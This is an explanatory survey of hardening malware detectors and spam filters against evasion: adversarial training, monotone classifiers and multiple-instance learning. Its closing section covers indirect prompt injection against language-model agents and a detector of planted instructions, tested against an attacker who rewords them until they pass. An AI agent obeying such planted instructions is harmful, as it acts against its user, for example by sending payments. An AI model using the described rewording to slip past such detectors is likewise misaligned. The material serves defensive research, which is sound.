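For a long time, researchers did not try adversarial training on detectors that read a Windows program's raw bytes, because generating the altered programs took too long. One strong attack took an average of 74 minutes per program, and a single pass through the training data needed 220,000 altered programs. Researchers have since cut that time sharply, partly by training on much weaker attacks than the ones the detector has to withstand.

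### What a static detector reads

Antivirus products often begin with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A Windows program file starts with headers that Windows uses to load it. A table of sections follows, then the sections themselves, which hold code, images, text and other data. The file may also have extra bytes after the last section, and Windows ignores these bytes when it loads the program.

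An attacker can change several parts of the file without affecting how the program runs. The oldest header is kept only for compatibility, and Windows needs just two of its fields, so the attacker can change the rest. Each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed size, which leaves unused gaps between sections that the attacker can fill. The attacker can also add sections that the program never uses, or replace instructions with others that have the same effect.

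Some detectors work directly on a file's bytes. MalConv, a neural network that researchers often use as a test target, takes up to two million bytes as input. Other detectors use summary features. The best-known feature set, EMBER, includes the file's size, the functions it imports, the names and sizes of its sections, the frequency of each byte value, and counts of items such as web addresses. The standard EMBER classifier combines many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

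Both kinds of detector can be sensitive to content that the program never uses. If half of a 200 KB malicious program is compressed data, which looks random, adding 200 KB of plain text lowers that share to a quarter without changing the malicious code.

### The Cylance incident

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could get known malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that uses a neural network. The researchers added harmless text from a video game to the malware. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered samples and all of the top ten malware programs from May 2019.

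*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, attributes the flaw to the model's heavy reliance on particular strings of text. Part of the system was meant to recognise trusted programs, and the added strings made malware resemble them. The maximum-entropy spam filter had a similar weakness, since a few strongly innocent words could outweigh everything else in a message.

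The company and the researchers disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to the warning, the researchers put the attack's success rate at about 85%, while the company put it at 50%. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but described it as a way past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances", not a universal bypass. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that the attack manipulated one type of feature.

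Cylance added checks for manipulated features to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It updated its cloud service first, then the software on customers' computers.

The company considered the flaw fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the changes to stop the researchers' particular strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on attacks against other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder.

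### Training on altered programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, hardened MalConv against three white-box attacks that change real programs:

- **IPR** edits instructions in place without changing what the program does.
- **Disp** moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- **Kreuk**, named after the researcher who introduced it, adds bytes at the end of the file.

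All three attacks use the detector's gradient to choose changes that make the program look more benign. In the tests, Disp and Kreuk could enlarge a file by up to 5%.

At its original speed, IPR would have needed about 31 years of computing to go through the training data once. Lucas and colleagues limited IPR and Disp in training to between one and ten passes over each program, instead of up to 200. They allowed Kreuk up to 200 because it took only seconds per program. They also sped up the code, cutting the time for five passes of IPR from 2,116 seconds to 132, and divided the work among more than 140 processes on thirteen servers. A training run then took between one and ten days.

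They tested each finished detector on 100 malicious programs, this time allowing every attack up to 200 passes. They set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The original MalConv caught 96.1% of unaltered malware at that rate.

| Attack | Success against original | Success after training on that attack | Unaltered malware caught after training on that attack | Success after training on all three |
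|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90% | 9% | 94.6% | 14% |
| IPR | 26% | 7% | 95.2% | 13% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 30% | 90.1% | 21% |

The detector trained on all three attacks caught 91.2% of unaltered malware, about five percentage points less than the original. Which detector would miss less malware overall depends on how many attackers use these methods. If everyone used Disp, the original would miss about 90% of malware and the hardened detector about 22%. The hardened detector would miss less overall if more than about 7% of malware arrived altered by Disp. This estimate is rough because the 100 test programs were ones that the original detector had caught with high confidence.

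Training on weak attacks gave most of the protection. Training on a single pass of Disp cut the success of the full attack from 90% to 30%. But stronger attacks did not always make better training data. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk additions of up to 5% of the file instead of 1%, the detector caught only 17% of unaltered malware, and the attack became more successful.

Unlike the Android experiments, this study also tested hardening on random changes. Training on random versions of Disp cut the attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on gradient-guided versions cut it to 13%. For Kreuk, the success rate was 79% after random training and 30% after gradient-guided training. Random IPR changes gave no protection. Most of the random training examples were probably easy for the detector to classify, so a defender might get better results by trying many random changes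 and keeping those that evaded it.

#### Protection against other attacks

Training on Disp also gave some protection against the attacks left out of training. Averaged over several training settings, it reduced IPR's success rate from 26% to 15% and Kreuk's from 84% to 65%. Training on IPR protected less against the other attacks, and in one case Disp still succeeded 76% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues also tested the detector trained on all three attacks on malware altered in other ways, such as by renaming and adding sections. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector.

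Another training method, Greedy, overwrites up to 1% of a file's bytes, choosing the ones that most influence the detector. The altered file usually no longer works as a program, so this is closer to a feature-space attack. Training on these files weakened all three real attacks, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 86%.

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* presents an improved version called GreedyBlock. On average, the resulting detectors were 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered files than those from earlier work, and training took 91% less computation. As with PDF detectors, examples that no attacker could use were still useful for training.

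*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) instead uses reinforcement learning to generate the attacks for hardening and limits them to changes that are possible in real programs, much as in the later work on Android.

### Thirty detectors compared

Studies of Windows detectors use different training data and attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on four measures: F1 on programs from the same period, F1 on programs from 2019 to 2022, robustness to attack, and speed on an ordinary processor. They averaged these four scores to get an overall score.

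The robustness test used 5,000 programs, each altered using up to 500 queries. The attacks overwrote the old header, inserted up to 4,096 bytes before the first section, or added sections from benign programs. The largest additions were megabytes in size.

| Detector | Input | F1, same period | F1, later programs | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | Summary features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
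| BBDnn | 100 KB of bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 2 MB of bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 500 KB of bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | Bytes arranged as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

These five detectors would have scored almost the same on an ordinary accuracy test. The EMBER trees ranked first overall, and retraining them takes only four minutes once the features are available, which helps a defender keep up with drift.

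BBDnn's robustness calls for more caution because, as Ponte and colleagues suggest, it may come from the network's small input window. If an attacker adds five megabytes after the first 100 KB, BBDnn reads none of it and its score stays the same. This protects against that attack, but it doesn't mean the network can recognise disguised malware. An attacker who inserted enough content near the start could instead push the malicious code out of the window. Lucas and colleagues had tested only small programs so that Disp could not succeed in this way.

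The robustness score also favours a short window. It is the area under a curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes, so it gives a 4,096-byte change little weight next to an addition of several megabytes. The comparison does not prove that the window is the cause, since the networks differ in other ways. A version of BBDnn with a longer window would test this directly.

Many of the 30 detectors were versions of these networks with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Some split a program into pieces, classify each piece and take a majority vote. For BBDnn, this lowered the robustness score from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.58. Ponte and colleagues think that pieces copied from benign programs outvoted the malicious ones. These additions were too large for the guarantee to cover. The versions with guarantees even had an advantage, because attacking them directly would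 have taken too much computing, so they were tested only on programs altered to fool other detectors.

The ranking includes no adversarially trained detectors. According to Ponte and colleagues, the fastest training method they considered had taken 5.7 days for three passes over a training set half the size of theirs, and some of the attack software was incomplete or unavailable. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether an adversarially trained MalConv would rank above the EMBER trees.

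### Wrong labels in retraining data

The EMBER trees ranked first for robustness, but attacks can still evade them often. For *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered real malware with five attack programs, one of them in two configurations, and usually kept the version that an EMBER classifier scored as least suspicious. In a collection sorted by malware family, the classifier missed 98.4% of the 18,750 programs it had detected before they were altered. In another collection, sorted by type, such as spyware, it missed 92.2% of 25,204.

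These rates are much higher than one would expect from the EXE-Bench result, partly because the attacker here could choose the best of several methods. One was packing, which wraps a program in code that unpacks it when it runs. The classifiers also differed in training data and thresholds. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered programs still worked, so some of the evasions may have been useless to an attacker. The attack programs they tried were much less successful against EMBER2024, a newer classifier with more features, and most leading antivirus products also resisted well.

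The collection lets defenders retrain on altered malware, but only if they label it correctly. Defenders often rely on other detectors for labels. If an altered program fools those detectors too, it enters the training data labeled as benign, and the new classifier learns to let similar programs through. The evasion then poisons the training data, even if the attacker never intended it to.

To measure this risk, Košťál and Jureček trained new classifiers on EMBER features. They varied the share of altered malware in the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of that malware labelled "benign" from none to all, which gave 99 classifiers for each collection. They then measured how much of a separate set of altered malware the classifiers failed to detect.

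In the family collection, 26.1% of altered malware evaded detection when the training data contained no altered malware. When altered malware, all of it mislabelled, made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% evaded detection. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 in both cases, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

Retraining with correct labels, by contrast, generally reduced evasion. In the family collection, retraining still helped when a tenth of the labels on altered malware were wrong, but did harm when a fifth or more were. The type collection tolerated somewhat more errors, perhaps because 72.9% of its altered malware had evaded detection before retraining, which left more room for improvement.

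These limits may not apply elsewhere. The family classifier had learned a narrow range of malware and caught only 27.5% of malicious programs in the type collection. The altered programs used for training and testing also came from the same attack programs, so the benefit of correct labels is weak evidence about new attacks. In practice, the errors would not be spread evenly, because programs that fool several detectors are the most likely to receive wrong labels. Those may well be the programs a defender most needs to catch.

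### How much training data attacks can supply

A new malware family presents a different difficulty, because defenders may have only a few examples to alter. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues that attack programs cannot be relied on to produce more. Let $V(m)$ be all the versions of malware $m$ that keep its function, and let $D$ be a detector that returns 0 for "benign". The versions that evade the detector are

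$$E(m,D)=\{m'\in V(m)\mid D(m')=0\}.$$

The argument has two steps:

1. The detector may catch every version in $V(m)$. Then $E(m,D)$ is empty, and no attack can produce an evasion.
2. Even if an evasion exists, the search for it may take arbitrarily long. No fixed number of attempts is enough for every combination of malware, detector and attack.

Rullo concludes that no attack program can guarantee even one evasion for every malware program and detector.

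The first step is correct but does not establish how often it happens. A detector that flags every file leaves no evasions, but it would be useless. For a usable detector, the frequency depends on which changes are permitted. If an attacker may only fill a few spare bytes, many malware programs probably have no evading version. If $V(m)$ contains every program with the same malicious function, it includes popular benign programs with the malware hidden inside, and a detector is unlikely to catch them all.

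The second step needs an unlimited number of versions. Four spare bytes allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so trying them all would eventually find any evasion among them. A limit on file size also makes the number of versions finite, although searching them all would usually take far too much computation.

An empty set is also good for the defender, because no attacker restricted to those changes can succeed. The defender could still lack examples of other ways the malware might develop, which is Rullo's concern. But training examples do not have to be successful evasions. Lucas and colleagues trained on altered programs whether or not those programs had fooled the detector.

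#### What the attacks produced

Rullo tested the argument by running eleven attacks on 285 malware programs, five from each of 57 families. White-box attacks ran for 15 steps and black-box attacks for 80. Individual attacks often failed, and one failed on 99% of the programs. But at least one attack succeeded on all but about five programs (1.7%), and every family had some evasions. Longer searches might have succeeded on those five as well.

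The attacks produced 4,336 evasions in total, or about 15 per malware program. The paper gives an average of only 1.383 per program for all the attacks combined, but that figure is the average for each attack, so the shortage of evasions was much less severe than the text suggests.

The number of examples also mattered less than which attack produced them. For the family Vflooder, MalConv at first caught one of ten new programs. It caught all ten after retraining on five examples from an attack that extends the header, but only four after retraining on 49 examples from another attack. Rullo attributes the difference to the variety of the examples, as McFadden and colleagues did for Android. The defender cannot easily know in advance which attack will supply useful examples, which is a stronger reason for concern than the formal argument.

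#### Training on malware that does not exist

Phantomware, the proposed alternative, does not alter programs. MalConv converts each program into 128 numbers before making its decision, and Phantomware works on those numbers. It starts from a benign program's representation $g$ and moves it towards the new malware family:

$$\tilde m = g+\alpha\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a weighted difference between the average malicious and benign representations, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The defender labels the result "malicious" and retrains only the last layer of the network. The defender can always produce as many examples as they want this way, even from a single malware program, but a real program may not be able to have those 128 numbers.

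In the main test, MalConv had seen only five programs from each target family. It caught 510 of 570 newer programs from those families, and with Phantomware it caught 558. The 60 programs it missed without Phantomware were all in 23 families, where detection rose from 74% to 95%. Rullo selected these families because MalConv had missed some of their test programs, then measured the improvement on the same programs. This favours any change to the detector, because it leaves out the families where detection could only stay the same or fall.

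The false-positive rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. Some of the synthetic examples lie very close to real benign programs, so training on them makes the detector more likely to flag similar software. The paper does not compare the detectors at equal false-positive rates, so it is unclear how much Phantomware improved the detector beyond making it flag more files.

Retraining on the evasions from all eleven attacks worked about as well as Phantomware, except in five families where Phantomware did better. The retraining on all eleven also raised false positives, to more than 10% in three cases. Phantomware's clearest advantage was speed. It needed about six minutes per family, while running all the attacks took 655 minutes.

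Phantomware also caught 96% of 1,961 programs altered to fool the original MalConv. Those attacks were not adapted to the retrained detector, so this test was much easier than the one Lucas and colleagues used, where the attacker had full knowledge of each hardened detector.

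## Monotone classifiers: detectors that added content cannot make less suspicious

Many attacks on spam filters and malware detectors only add content, such as innocent words or code from benign apps. Retraining teaches a detector to discount the additions it has seen, but attackers can find others. The main alternative is to restrict the classifier so that no addition can lower the suspicion score it assigns.

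A classifier $f$ is monotone if raising any feature never lowers the malicious score. Write $x \le x'$ when no feature is lower in $x'$ than in $x$. Then

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

Suppose a monotone detector flags malware with features $x$ because its score $f(x)$ is at or above the threshold $\tau$. If adding content never lowers a feature, the altered malware has features $x' \ge x$, so $f(x') \ge f(x) \ge \tau$ and the detector still flags it. This holds even for a white-box attacker who can add unlimited content.

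A linear filter is monotone if none of its weights is negative. The small filter that scored the prize message gave each office word a weight of −0.9, which a monotone version has to replace with zero. A genuine order confirmation from a new supplier, with four links and three office words, would then score 1.7 and go to the spam folder. To let it through, the defender could lower the constant from −2.5 to −4.3:

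| Message | Ordinary filter | Monotone filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prize message with two links | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| The same, with three office words added | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Genuine order confirmation | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Prize message with one link | +1.3 | −0.5 |

Adding office words no longer helps the spammer, but the monotone filter misses the one-link prize message that the ordinary filter catches. Since innocent words can't make a message less suspicious, the defender has to accept more misses or more false alarms.

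### What monotone detectors have cost

A monotone classifier can still use a sign of innocence that attackers can't fake, as long as the feature records its absence. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) does this with a feature that is 1 if a program lacks a particular trusted company's digital signature. An attacker can easily remove a signature, but that raises the feature to 1, and they would struggle to obtain the signature needed to lower it to 0.

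Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of features of Windows programs and dropped those that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They recorded only whether a packer had compressed a program, not which one. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware and the monotone one 61.9%. They call the difference the cost of security. It reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the loss of features, since the monotone classifier had only about half as many.

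Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained malware detectors and spam filters with and without negative weights, then attacked them by adding content:

| Detector | Caught without attack: ordinary | Caught without attack: non-negative | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
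| Malware detector using six-byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 email | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 email | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter for the 2006 email, and adding four was enough for the 2007 email. The non-negative version also had lower precision (the share of flagged inputs that are malicious) in all four comparisons, so a stricter threshold alone can't explain the lost detections.

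Defenders can avoid most of this loss in detection by running both kinds of classifier and flagging whatever either one flags. In one test by Incer and colleagues, such a pair caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, about as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone classifier caught 56%, and adding content could not get that malware past it. The other 17% could still evade detection because only the ordinary classifier caught it.

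Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. In 2019 it reported that its monotone models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but that one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught. Microsoft had less confidence in signatures than Incer and colleagues did. It described attackers who impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and its monotone models ignore certificates.

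### When adding content lowers a feature

Added content let 0.6% of files evade the non-negative MalConv, although it should not have made any file look less suspicious. MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a special padding value. Malicious files were shorter on average, so the network had learned to count padding as weak evidence of malware, and added content replaced some of it. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies also evaded this network by appending content, and attributes the weakness to the layer that converts bytes into numbers, which keeps the network from being truly monotone even when all its weights are non-negative.

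The proof therefore requires both the classifier and the feature extractor to be monotone, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains. A feature extractor is monotone if added content never lowers a feature. EMBER's features for Windows programs don't meet this condition because some of them are proportions. Adding text to a file lowers the share of every byte value that the text does not contain.

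When Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs, careful choice of features provided most of the protection. With EMBER's features, a monotone neural network withstood all the attacks on 71.5% of the programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. With 40 features chosen because their values are hard to lower, the monotone network withstood every attack, but its AUC was only 69.0%. An ordinary random forest with the same 40 features had an AUC of 94.6% and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of the programs, although without any guarantee.

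They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone classifier of some set of features. If no permitted change can turn a detector's "malicious" verdict into "benign", that verdict is itself a feature that the attacker cannot lower. The result therefore does not tell a defender how to find a robust detector.

### Judging an email by its worst part

Good words work because an ordinary filter adds up evidence from the whole message. Multiple-instance learning instead splits each input into parts, called instances, and treats the input as malicious if at least one part is. The training data needs labels only for whole inputs. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, applied this to spam. Their filter estimates a probability $p_j$ that each part is spam and combines them:

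$$P(\text{spam}) = 1-\prod_j (1-p_j).$$

If a sales pitch scores 0.9 and a block of innocent text scores 0.05, a message containing both scores $1 - 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.905$, so adding the innocent text does not lower the score.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried several ways of splitting a message, including cutting it in half. The method that worked best sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and innocent groups. They used 36,674 emails in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next, and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. A filter that missed every altered message would still catch about 50% of the spam.

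| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

The thresholds were set so that 90% of blocked messages were spam. This standard is lenient because about two-thirds of the email was spam. A filter that catches 98% of the spam at that setting also blocks roughly a fifth of legitimate messages.

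The filter that cut messages in half was easy to defeat. It caught only 50.6% of spam when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered good words throughout the message instead of appending them. Sorting words by type avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that added words can't lower a message's score, because good words can lower the score of the part they join. Suppose the spam-like part scores 0.5 and the innocent part 0.3, for a combined score of 0.65. If more good words lower the innocent part's score to 0.01, the combined score falls to about 0.5. When the researchers added every good word in the filter's vocabulary to all of the spam, the word-sorting filter caught 74.3% of it, compared with 5.7% for logistic regression. They considered both filters defeated for practical purposes.

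They also compared this defence with retraining. After they added ten good words to half of the spam in the training data, logistic regression caught about 75% of spam under the 500-word attack. The filter that sorted words by type fell to about 88% but still caught the most. When they added 30 or more good words to the training spam, adding good words to a message began to make it easier to catch. Retraining worked well, but the good words in training and testing came from the same list of 1,000. The multiple-instance filter had resisted the attack without being trained on any altered spam.

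### MalSets: the two ideas combined

Herzog and colleagues combine multiple-instance learning with monotone classification in MalSets, an Android malware detector. Each feature that Drebin's extractor finds in an app, such as a permission or a web address, is a short piece of text, and MalSets treats each one as a separate instance:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each feature into 3,072 numbers.
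2. A small neural network reduces these to 200.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature in the app produced.
4. A linear formula without negative weights turns the 200 highest values into a score.

If $\phi_j(s)$ is the value that feature $s$ produces in position $j$, an app with the set of features $S$ scores

$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j \max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0.$$

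For example, an app's permission to send text messages might produce (0.9, 0.1) in two of the positions, and its settings screen (0.2, 0.3). The highest values in each position are then (0.9, 0.3). Adding an advertising screen with (0.1, 0.2) changes neither maximum. Adding one with (0.1, 0.6) raises the second maximum to 0.6, and the score can't fall because no weight is negative.

The network in step 2 may have negative weights, because it handles one feature at a time and so cannot use one to offset another. This flexibility seems to matter for accuracy. To make the neural network DeepDrebin monotone, Herzog and colleagues had to ban negative weights in every layer, and its F1 score on unaltered apps fell from 37.5% to 13.1%. Banning them only in the last layer gave no protection against the white-box greedy attack. Taking the highest values is also not enough on its own, since with an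 unrestricted formula in step 4 the greedy attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, because the attacker could raise values that the formula counted as evidence that an app was benign.

#### Results

The researchers used the same apps and the same kind of monthly updates as McFadden and colleagues. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on those from July 2022 to December 2024. They compared MalSets with twelve existing detectors under five attacks, which added at most 100 pieces of benign code to each app. Here too, they calculated how the attacks would change the features without building the altered apps.

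None of the twelve was proactively trained. The closest comparison with retraining is a test in which the greedy attacker altered every malicious app and the monthly updates included the altered versions. The last two columns show the results.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Greedy attack success | F1, retrained on altered apps | Attack success, retrained on altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |
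| MalSets with unrestricted formula | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 100% | 7.5% | 79.6% |
| Drebin | 30.5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |

MalSets did much better than the earlier monotone detectors and about as well as an ordinary random forest. The zero success rate of the attacks on MalSets follows from the proof, so the attacks mainly tested whether the software worked as intended.

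With retraining, the unrestricted version's F1 score was only 1.7 points below that of MalSets when every malicious app was altered, a small difference given the variation between training runs. Without an attack, it was almost ten points higher than that of MalSets. A defender who expects few attackers to add benign code might therefore prefer the unrestricted version with regular retraining. However, its F1 score fell to 30.3%, further behind MalSets, when the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was benign, so that analysts would be unlikely to select it for labelling.

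Herzog and colleagues emphasise that MalSets loses 20.2% of its F1 score by being monotone, compared with 22.8% for Drebin and 37.2% for boosted decision trees. In percentage points, however, MalSets loses 9.7 and Drebin only 6.9. They also compare F1 scores rather than detection at a fixed, low false-positive rate, so the comparison does not show how MalSets would perform at a false-positive rate an app store could tolerate.

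The text encoder lets MalSets use features that first appear after training, while the other detectors are limited to 10,000 features. That limit matters more for a monotone detector, which must score a benign app at least as high as a malicious one if the benign app contains all the malicious app's features. The researchers found this problem in 32% of malware when the detector used 10,000 features and in 3% when it could use all of them. But a version with a fixed list of 100,000 features and no text encoder had an F1 score of 40.5%, slightly above that of MalSets, so a longer list may be enough.

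### Where retraining is still needed

The guarantee covers only malware that the detector already catches, and only attackers who do nothing but add content. A spammer can instead rewrite the sales pitch, and a malware author can pack a program to hide its contents. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone classification to logs of what a program does when it runs, so extra activity cannot lower the score. This helps against packing, but malware that recognises the test environment can stay idle and leave little in the log.

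Content can also fail to reach the classifier. Added material can push malicious code out of a short input window, and the PDF attack hid keywords by writing them in an unusual encoding.

Some substitutions lower one feature and raise another. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of replacing one Windows function with an equivalent. A detector that added the counts of the two functions together would be unaffected by the swap. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its guarantee holds only if those examples include every kind of change the attacker can make, so the defender again has to anticipate the attacker.

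In tests with EMBER's features and 1,033 altered programs, ERDALT resisted the attacks on 96.0% of malware, with an AUC of 93.0%. Adversarial training of a random forest gave about 95% robustness and a higher AUC of 97.6%. Dropping every feature that an attack had lowered gave a random forest 100% robustness and an AUC of 95.2%. The test attacks came from the same toolkit as the examples, which favours all three methods.

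Monotone detectors also need retraining because of drift. The one that Incer and colleagues trained on scans up to March 2013 at first caught 57.1% of malware with 1.0% false positives, but on scans from June 2014 it caught 44.3% with 4.6% false positives. Retraining carries a risk that monotonicity does not remove. Herzog and colleagues point out that an attacker could add malicious features to benign apps that end up in the training data, teaching the detector to ignore those features.

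## Malicious instructions in text: hardening detectors that protect language models

A language model agent reads emails, web pages and files for its user, and can act on them by sending a message or making a payment. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in one of those texts, and the agent may carry it out as though it came from the user. A defender can put a classifier in front of the agent to flag such instructions, but the attacker can reword them until they pass. The attacker can replace any word as long as the instruction keeps its meaning, whereas malware has parts that must stay for it to work.

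### Judging a sentence in its context

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that checks text one sentence at a time and deletes whatever it flags before the agent sees the text. Vorobeychik had also worked on RAD and on the PDF experiments with conserved features.

Whether a sentence is malicious depends on where it appears and what the user asked for. "Send the deposit to the account below" is normal in a landlord's letter if the user has asked the agent to pay the rent, but out of place in a restaurant review. Most earlier detectors did not take the user's request into account.

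The features here come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. If $\phi$ is the encoder, $q$ the user's request, $s$ the whole text and $s_{-j}$ the text without sentence $s_j$, the detector describes that sentence by

$$x_j=\big(\phi(s_j),\;\; \phi([q;s])-\phi([q;s_{-j}])\big).$$

The first part describes the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the request and text together. Each part has 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network turns all 2,048 into a probability that the sentence is malicious. The detector removes the sentence if the probability exceeds 0.5. Training adjusts only the small network. The detector adds almost nothing to the agent's running time.

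Liu and colleagues had a language model write the training data, based on examples from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents in banking, travel and the workplace chat service Slack. The model generated documents, user requests and malicious instructions separately. The researchers then inserted the instructions at random points in the documents, which gave 24,665 labelled sentences for training.

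### Shifted embeddings and rewritten sentences

To harden the detector, the researchers minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,L_{\text{altered}}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss on the original training documents, and $L_{\text{altered}}$ is the loss after a simulated attacker has changed the malicious sentences. $\alpha$ is the effective share of altered data, so $\alpha=0$ means no hardening and $\alpha=0.01$ gives the altered data 1% of the weight. The researchers tried nine positive values of $\alpha$, from 0.001 to 0.4, with two simulated attackers.

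One attacker shifts the embedding. It looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the detector most wrong about a malicious sentence:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon_i} L(g_\theta(x+\delta),\,\text{malicious}).$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the small network. Each limit $\epsilon_i$ is a quarter of the average size of the numbers in that part of the description. The attacker starts from a random point within the limits, takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to stay within the limits. The training program repeats this for every batch, so the attacks adapt as the detector changes.

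The shifted numbers may not match any sentence. A writer can change a word but cannot change just one number in an embedding by 0.02, and most points between the embeddings of two real sentences match no text. The simulated attacker can also shift the two parts of the description independently, whereas rewording a sentence changes both at once. Tong and colleagues' simulated attacker could likewise produce PDF features that might not match any working file.

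The other attacker produces real text. A language model rewrites each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, keeping its purpose. The researchers discard duplicates and unusable answers, insert the remaining rewrites into the documents and recompute the embeddings. The language model gets no feedback from the detector, and the researchers generate the rewrites only once, so this attacker is much weaker than one who keeps revising an instruction until it works.

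### What hardening gained and cost

Liu and colleagues tested the detectors against that kind of persistent attacker, which they had not used in training. A different language model rewrote each instruction over six rounds and received feedback on how the protected agent had responded after each attempt. This black-box attack allows fewer queries than the attacks on Android detectors and spam filters.

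The study measures how the detector's errors affect the agent, and does not report false-negative or false-positive rates for sentences. "Attack success" is the share of all attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, which differs from the definition used for malware. An instruction that gets past the detector can still fail because the agent ignores it. False positives show up as a fall in the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, because the detector has deleted something the agent needed.

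The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. AgentDyn is a second set of tests. It has longer tasks, and its tools and attack goals do not appear in the training data. It is a fairer test than AgentDojo, because the prompts used to generate the training data included 5 of AgentDojo's 21 malicious goals.

| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
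|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Not hardened | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted embeddings, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Rewritten text, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted embeddings, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Rewritten text, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The unhardened detector provided most of the protection. Hardening it with α = 0.01 cut attack success on AgentDojo from 8.0% to 3.8%, but also lowered the share of tasks completed by seven or eight percentage points. If the agent obeys instructions that get past the detector as often as it obeys them with no detector, the false-negative rate was roughly 15% before hardening and 7% after.

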